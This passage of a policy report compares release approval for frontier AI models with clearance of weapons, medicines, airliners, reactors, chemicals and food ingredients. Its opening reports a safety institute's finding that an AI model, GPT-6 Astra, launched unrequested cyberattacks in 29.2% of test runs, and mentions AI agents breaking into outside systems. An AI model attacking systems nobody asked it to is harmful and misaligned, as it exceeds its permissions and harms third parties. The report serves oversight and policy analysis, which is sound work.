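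The gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance if AISI ran enough trials. For example, the percentages would match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. A rough 95% interval for the difference would then run from 8 to 37 percentage points, so it would be fairly clear that Astra did worse, but the size of the difference would be uncertain.

The 29.2% also doesn't predict how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI switched off the classifiers to examine the model itself, but the public gets the model with them on, and they might have stopped many of these attacks. The test shows how much OpenAI depends on the classifiers, and repeating the same runs with them on would be useful.

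There is no public sign that the finding changed the release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, and AISI reported 25 days later. OpenAI may have seen the result earlier, since the institute tested a pre-release version, but the company's own Critical rating already gave it reason to restrict the strongest cyber abilities. News that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came the same day as AISI's report, but the press attributed that decision to OpenAI's internal tests.

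AISI's published figures at least let outsiders compare a government's findings with the developer's. The American government had much more influence over the release of GPT-5.6 but published no comparable findings.

### The White House accord

By late September, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the administration was looking for commitments that covered more than testing before launch. On September 29, President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the name the administration now prefers for AI.

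Each company agreed to four layers of control, which the law firm Baker Botts set out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and attempts to get into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor independently assesses the controls.
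4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third and fourth layers could fill gaps in auditing and board oversight. But none of the four layers gives the government a role in the release decision or sets a maximum level of risk for models. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if the company had made them too weak.

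Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism, but it could still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggested in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A person harmed by a model might then argue that its developer was careless not to use an outside auditor.

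The administration also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It was to report within 120 days of its announcement on October 4, or by February 1, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early November its vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to set out within a week or two all the federal laws that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

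The accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when officials met representatives of the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but judging the audits will be much harder unless the companies publish them.

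## How do armed forces clear a new weapon or system for use?

The US military requires a named person to accept the risk of using a new weapon. Neither the White House accord nor California's SB 53 requires this for the release of an AI model. Engineers list the weapon's hazards, and someone with enough authority signs for each risk that remains. Lawyers decide whether the law of war permits the weapon, and testers try it in realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior leaders of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

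A weapon is dangerous by design, so these checks mostly concern harm to the wrong people, such as the crew, friendly troops and civilians.

### The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety, has eight steps, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess each one, choose ways to reduce the risk, make the changes and check that they worked. Someone then accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the programme tracks that risk for the rest of the system's life.

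Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work, and anything less is negligible. The matrix in NDIA's slides assigns a risk level to each combination. The probabilities below are the standard's example figures for one item over its lifetime.

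| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

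A programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a High risk goes to the top acquisition official in the army, navy or air force. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the people who will use the weapon must formally agree, as AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* explains.

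Suppose the army is buying 10,000 missiles, and a stray electric current could fire a missile's motor while a crew is loading it. The accident could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic (1). Engineers estimate that it would happen to one missile in 500, so its probability is Occasional (C). Together these give the code 1C, which is a High risk. Across all 10,000 missiles, the army could expect 20 accidents.

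The standard ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it, and ranks both above warnings and training. The engineers can't remove the motor, so they choose an igniter that ordinary stray currents can't set off and add a metal block that stays in place until launch. Their tests support a new estimate of one in 50,000. This lowers the code to 1D, the risk to Serious, and the expected number of accidents to 0.2. To reach Medium, they would have to get the estimate below one in a million.

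The programme executive officer may decide that this is good enough if the users' representative agrees. The officer has to sign before a crew loads the first live missile, even for a test. According to NDIA's slides, the department has required since March 2007 that someone accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. If accidents in service show that the estimate was too low, someone has to accept the higher risk.

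The matrix puts very different probabilities in the same level. A missile with a one in 1,100 chance of this accident would also be Remote, although the army could expect nine accidents instead of 0.2, and the same officer could accept both risks. According to an NDIA presentation on the standard's history, a committee chose the figures and had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

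Engineers assess software differently because past failures are a poor guide to how often a new program will fail. They grade each software function by how much control it has over something dangerous and how bad the result could be. The grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the function. Any of that work they skip counts as a risk that someone has to accept.

The current edition dates from 2012 and was first changed in September 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists it as active. By 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in it. According to NDIA, the Air Force was to draft a successor, 882F, if a joint safety board recommended one.

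### Legal review

A missile that is safe to load may still be illegal to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do so while they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, so a review just before delivery would be late.

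Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one treaty bans lasers designed to blind people. They also ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a commander could aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A weapon that passes could still be used unlawfully, for example against a hospital.

Article 36 is in force, but it doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and relatively few states are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, now mainly under a 2020 directive on the law of war.

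### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human action. A homing missile that only chases the aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development begins and once before troops get it. The research chief must also give approval at the first stage, and the acquisition chief at the second.

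Before fielding, they have to verify that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including things an enemy might do to it;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended;
- trained operators can understand its controls and switch it off;
- staff will watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures;
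- lawyers have finished their review.

Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, it needs both approvals again.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles heading for a ship or base. It sets no numerical limit on mistaken attacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and has the research chief oversee how thresholds are set.

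The Pentagon may have used the senior review very little. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement indicating that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver.

The 2023 version was due for replacement by September 3, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update it and required him to review it every year. No public sign of a new version seems to have appeared by early December.

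A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without Congress. In the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) proposed to put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, so that those leaders could not change them without Congress.

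### Independent operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in combat-like conditions. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because the services had too much interest in passing the weapons they wanted to buy. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and doesn't work for any of the programmes under test.

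By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director has no veto, and the secretary can buy a weapon that did badly, but a public failure is hard to ignore. In 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after it did poorly in operational tests, although the army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

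The law remains in force, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. A Senate committee has since proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If that command also bought weapons, it would have the conflict of interest that Congress created the office to avoid.

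### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators concluded that a pipe had probably burst and sprayed seawater on electrical equipment. The reactor shut down, and the crew couldn't empty the ballast tanks fast enough to rise.

During *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard, workers used ultrasound to check 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints and found that about 14% were substandard. If the others were similar, it went to sea with some 400 bad joints.

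The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme within months. It covers only the parts that keep water out and bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the shipyard must hold "objective quality evidence", meaning a statement of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a weld, this could be the metal's test certificate, an X-ray and the inspector's signature. Without these records, the Navy doesn't certify the submarine for unrestricted diving, even if the weld is sound.

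The Navy also divides the decision. The programme manager runs the budget and schedule but can't waive a technical requirement unless a separate engineering authority agrees, and a safety office audits both. If workers later open a certified pipe, they have to produce new evidence for it.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost no submarine with SUBSAFE certification and one without it, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard.

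That is an excellent record, but it isn't all due to SUBSAFE. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines. In the 18 years before *Thresher* sank, the Navy lost only two submarines, one after a battery explosion and one after a collision, and SUBSAFE wouldn't have directly prevented either accident.

The programme also depends on honest records. For more than 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The fraud came to light in 2017. An auditor who only checked that the Navy's paperwork for the castings was complete would have missed the fraud.

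### The Trinity calculation

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb seem to have written down much less about the worst hazard they considered. In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this couldn't happen, and colleagues returned to the question before the Trinity test on July 16, 1945.

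No full safety report written before the test appears to be public. Most accounts of the early calculations come from later histories and memories, which conflict. In 1959, an interviewer reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected the story and said nobody had calculated such a probability.

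Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed the best-known report on the question in August 1946, after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air at each temperature with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the loss was always at least 1.6 times the gain.

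They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also said that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. A margin of 1.6 and a request for more experiments would have been useful to whoever had to approve the test.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 experts at the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. They expected about six megatons and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

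### Waivers, urgent fielding and unfinished tests

Most of the rules have exceptions, because in wartime troops without a new defence may die while testers finish their work. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need".

On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of getting the information they need. A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will give interim approval while others complete the paperwork.

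Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is sensible. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. That makes refusals easier to challenge, but it could encourage busy officials to approve doubtful requests. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo as a "corrected copy" in November, so some of these terms may have changed.

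Peacetime programmes also field weapons before they finish testing them. The US Marine Corps declared its F-35 fighters ready for combat in 2015 and used them in combat in 2018, but the aircraft did not finish its initial operational testing until 2023. By the time officials approved full production in March 2024, the manufacturer had built about 1,000 F-35s.

The Mark 14 torpedo is a well-documented failure. The US Navy had live-tested its secret magnetic exploder only twice before entering the Second World War, both times in 1926, and one of those tests failed. Submarine crews soon reported torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or didn't explode at all. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the weapon, blamed the crews.

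In July 1943, USS *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese ship with its first torpedoes, then moved into an ideal position and fired nine more, none of which exploded. Tests in Hawaii then showed that the firing pin often jammed in a direct hit. The Navy fixed the pin that autumn, almost two years after entering the war. A few more live tests in peacetime would probably have revealed the torpedo's faults.

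### How the military adopts commercial AI models

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its three million personnel. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

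Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, suppliers' ability to deploy their latest models with the military within 30 days of public release was to be a "primary procurement criterion", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) noted that Microsoft had taken 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud.

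The 30-day target leaves little time to find new faults. GPT-6 Astra began its public release on September 3, 2026, so a supplier would have had until October 3 to meet the target. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on Astra's unrequested attacks on September 28, which would have left the military five days to consider them.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Hegseth counted test and evaluation among the barriers. On its face, the board's power covers most of the department's own safety policies, but the board can't override Congress's rules on operational testing.

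NSPM-11 requires the department and the intelligence agencies to update their buying procedures by October 3 so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly. It also requires the AI they adopt to be reliable and controllable, and officials to submit standard methods for testing it by the same date. The memorandum sets no minimum score and doesn't require a named official to accept the remaining risk of each model.

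### Whether the weapons rules apply to these models

How the weapons rules apply to a model depends mostly on what the military uses it for. The same model could be used to summarise emails, suggest targets or control a drone.

| Rule | Staff chatbot | Software that suggests targets to a commander | Weapon that chooses and attacks targets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | No | No, if a person selects each target | Yes, unless exempt or waived |
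| Legal review of weapons | No | Yes if it is part of a new weapon, otherwise uncertain | Yes |
| MIL-STD-882E | Not normally | If it is part of a system that the standard covers | Yes |
| Operational testing | No weapons test | Yes if it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Yes, with independent oversight for major or specially chosen programmes |

A staff chatbot instead goes through the department's cybersecurity approval, known as an authorisation to operate. The official who signs it is mainly accepting the risk that someone will steal data or break into the system. The approval doesn't normally establish whether the model's advice is good enough for the decisions people will use it to make.

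A general-purpose model can also affect a weapon by writing its software. Rules that took effect on September 8, 2026 require a person to review any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security. Programmers must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

The hardest cases involve software that suggests targets. The Pentagon says its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. But a targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026 discusses future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A commander who has seconds to approve each of a hundred suggestions formally selects the targets, even if the software has made nearly all the choices.

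CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software and people, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring more commercial models under the weapons rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

Directive 3000.09 also excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". If the military used a model like GPT-6 Astra to break into an enemy's computers and shut down a power station without human direction, the model wouldn't need the senior review that an armed drone needs.

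## How do civilian industries clear a new product?

An armed force that clears a weapon is usually also its buyer, and its own troops share the danger. Civilian companies sell medicines, aircraft and food ingredients to people who can rarely judge the risk for themselves. In the United States, a new medicine, airliner or nuclear reactor needs a regulator's approval. The maker of a new chemical must notify a regulator and wait, while the maker of a food ingredient can often decide alone that it is safe, without telling anyone.

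| Product | What starts the review | How long it takes | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine with a new active ingredient | An application to sell it, after trials on people | About 8 or 12 months | The company can't sell it |
| Airliner | An application to certify the design | Roughly 5 to 9 years for a new design | It can't enter service |
| Nuclear reactor | An application to build it | Several years | Nobody can build or run it |
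| Chemical | A plan to make or import a chemical that isn't on the national inventory | 90 days by law, usually longer | The company must wait, but before 2016 it could start |
| Food ingredient "generally recognized as safe" | Nothing, unless the company volunteers | No wait | The company can sell it |

### Medicines

A company first tests a possible drug in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for human trials, which it can begin 30 days later unless the FDA orders a hold. Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 100 people and are used mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, with roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, measure its benefits and side effects, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company can sell the drug only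 if the FDA then agrees that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use.

These stages limit how many people take a drug while little is known about it, but they can miss rare harms. By the rule of three, even a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure can't rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. Companies therefore have to keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can order more studies or withdraw the drug.

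Before 1962, the American system for approving drugs was closer to notification with a waiting period. Under a 1938 law, a company filed evidence that a drug was safe and could sell it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell filed an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was thin and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She learned from a letter in the *British Medical Journal*, not from the application, that some patients had suffered nerve damage. She then asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company couldn't provide.

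By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA never approved it as a sedative, but Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials. Investigators identified 17 affected babies in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

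Kelsey had kept the drug off the market, but a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. In October 1962, Congress barred companies from selling a new drug without the FDA's approval. It also required them to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and trial patients generally had to give consent.

The reform had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. The fall had begun before 1962, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless, so these figures don't show how many patients went without a good medicine. But the reviews did cause delays, and by the late 1980s they often took more than two years. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Reviews are much faster as a result, although the industry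 now funds a large share of the review of its own products.

### Large aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner in three steps. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to build aircraft to that design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

To get the type certificate, engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade the severity of the effects. A catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard. No single fault may cause such a failure, and under FAA guidance each kind should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

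Regulators derived that figure from rough accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that a design might have 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each failure to occur at most once per billion flight hours.

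Nobody can test this directly, because 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the target. A system that relies on one such sensor misses the target by a factor of 10,000. The calculation is wrong if the two sensors aren't independent, for example because ice can block both.

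The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks for it. Boeing has had a unit of these employees since 2009. They know the aircraft better than an outsider would, but Boeing pays them and sets their colleagues' deadlines.

### The 737 MAX

In January 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. The FAA therefore concentrated on what had changed. Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the changes small. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed the training.

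The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move that part by at most 0.6 degrees at a time and needed readings from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also let MCAS act on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

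Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't give the FAA this result, according to a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the officials responsible knew how powerful Boeing was making it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, the Transportation Department's inspector general later reported.

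On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard. FAA staff soon estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, the same system brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

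The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees can act on the agency's behalf, and requires the agency to review new safety-critical features before it delegates the checks.

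Congress kept delegation, and it is hard to see how the FAA could certify airliners without it. Delegation was probably only part of the problem, because an independent FAA engineer who had only Boeing's file would not have known about the ten-second simulator result either.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally licenses a reactor twice, once before construction and again before operation. Companies can now apply for both permissions together, which reduces the risk of finishing a plant they can't run. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for two new reactors in March 2008 and got their combined licences in February 2012. The first of the two began commercial operation in July 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

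An applicant has to show that the plant can withstand specified accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, even if some backup equipment fails. Engineers also use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often chains of failures would lead to disaster.

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years. Two diesel generators can take over, but each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the staff restore power too late to save the reactor core one time in five. With independent failures, the yearly chance of this accident is:

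1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/250,000

Now suppose the analysts overlooked that both generators stand in the same basement, where a flood disables the pair in one power cut in 1,000. Including the floods raises the chance of losing both from 4 in 10,000 to about 14 in 10,000, and the yearly chance of the accident more than triples, to about 1 in 71,000.

Engineers add up the results for many such chains. The commission's benchmark for core damage from all causes is less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

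At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, one flood from the sea could disable most of the backup generators, and this connection was overlooked. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, although the plant's defences were designed for less than six. Managers treated the estimate as hypothetical and commissioned further study. TEPCO gave the estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 metres knocked out all but one of the plant's diesel generators, and three reactors melted down.

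Japan's nuclear regulator used to belong to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that this system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind its formal procedures. Japan set up an independent regulator in 2012.

Claims for damages after an accident can't replace a licence in the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps the industry's liability for an accident. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but the damage could far exceed the money available.

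### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical's structure, uses, expected volume and likely effects on workers and the environment. The company must include any test results it has, but it generally doesn't have to run new tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly had to predict a chemical's effects from data on similar chemicals.

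Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical when the review period ended unless the EPA had acted. To demand tests, the EPA had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure would be substantial, which was hard to do without test results. According to the GAO's 2005 report, the EPA had taken action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or 11%.

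In June 2016 Congress reversed the default. The EPA now has to reach a conclusion about every new chemical, and it can't take costs into account when judging the risk:

- If the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the EPA must restrict or ban it.
- If it may present such a risk, or the EPA has too little information to judge, the agency must issue an order that sets limits or requires tests. It must also issue an order if people or the environment could have substantial exposure.
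- If the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start.

The deadline is still 90 days, with a possible extension to 180. If the EPA misses it, the company gets its fee back but has to keep waiting.

The GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within the 90-day deadline, partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed. These delays carry their own risks, because a new chemical may be safer than the one it would replace, and some 62,000 older chemicals went onto the EPA's original inventory without any review of this kind.

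A review can also cover too little. In 2009 the EPA allowed DuPont to make the chemical GenX on condition that it capture 99% of what the process would release. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned from their local newspaper that researchers had found GenX in the river that supplied their drinking water. Chemours, which had taken over the factory from DuPont, said much of it came from a different process that had been producing GenX as a by-product since about 1980. By-products are generally exempt from the notice requirement, and the EPA's order covered only the deliberate manufacture of GenX.

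### Food ingredients

For nearly 70 years, food companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without telling the FDA, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). In 1958 Congress required food additives to have FDA approval before sale, but exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) says the exemption, known as GRAS, was originally meant for common ingredients such as vinegar and flour.

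The formal standard is as strict as the one for an additive. A company needs evidence of the same quantity and quality, enough to show a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the data that establish safety must be public. But the company can judge for itself whether it has met this standard.

Since 1998 companies have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, counts 1,309 notices up to March 2025:

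| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| The FDA had no questions | 961 |
| The company asked the FDA to stop its evaluation | 231 |
| The FDA found the evidence insufficient | 23 |
| Still under evaluation | 94 |

The FDA formally rejected the evidence in only about 2% of the completed cases, but companies withdrew another 19%. Some of those companies probably expected a rejection. Holland & Knight report that the FDA made its new proposal partly because products have stayed on the market after such withdrawals.

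Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have introduced without notifying the FDA. A 2011 study, based on industry interviews and published records, estimated about 1,000 in human food. The FDA uses that as its lower limit, assumes an upper limit of 3,000 for human and animal food together, and takes the midpoint of 2,000. If the midpoint is right, companies have introduced roughly three ingredients without notice for every two notices they have filed. The midpoint is only a working assumption, though, and it excludes another 1,740 flavourings that a flavour industry association's expert panel has judged safe.

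A food ingredient can reach consumers before the regulator examines its safety, as tara flour did. In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest used the flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree, in a lentil and leek dish that it recalled after about 400 reports of illness. According to Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026), the reports described stomach trouble, liver damage and hospital stays. Only after these reports did the FDA ask for records showing that the company had concluded the flour was safe. It later decided that tara flour did not meet the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) standard. Food Engineering notes that Daily Harvest identified the flour only as a possible cause of the illnesses and that the FDA had not confirmed the link.

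### The proposed change to the food rules

In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of letting companies conclude that their food ingredients are safe without notifying the agency. The FDA had long argued that compulsory notices would take too many resources, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). It reversed that position in August 2026 with a proposed rule that would generally require companies to notify it of their conclusions. In early December the rule was still a proposal, and HHS, the FDA's parent department, was accepting public comments until December 9.

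Under the proposal, a company would send the FDA a notice describing a new ingredient, how it is made, how much people are likely to eat and why it is safe. The FDA would have 45 days to check that the notice was complete. It would then have up to 360 days for the full review, instead of the current 180, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). The company could sell the ingredient during this time, so the public might eat it for a year before the FDA reached a view.

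For one year, companies could send in a short filing for ingredients already on sale, without the underlying safety data. Other exceptions would cover uses the FDA has already examined, but Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that a notice the company had withdrawn would not count.

According to National Law Review's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply with the notice requirement. If the FDA published the rule on June 1, 2027, it would take effect on July 31, and companies would have until the end of January 2029 to comply.

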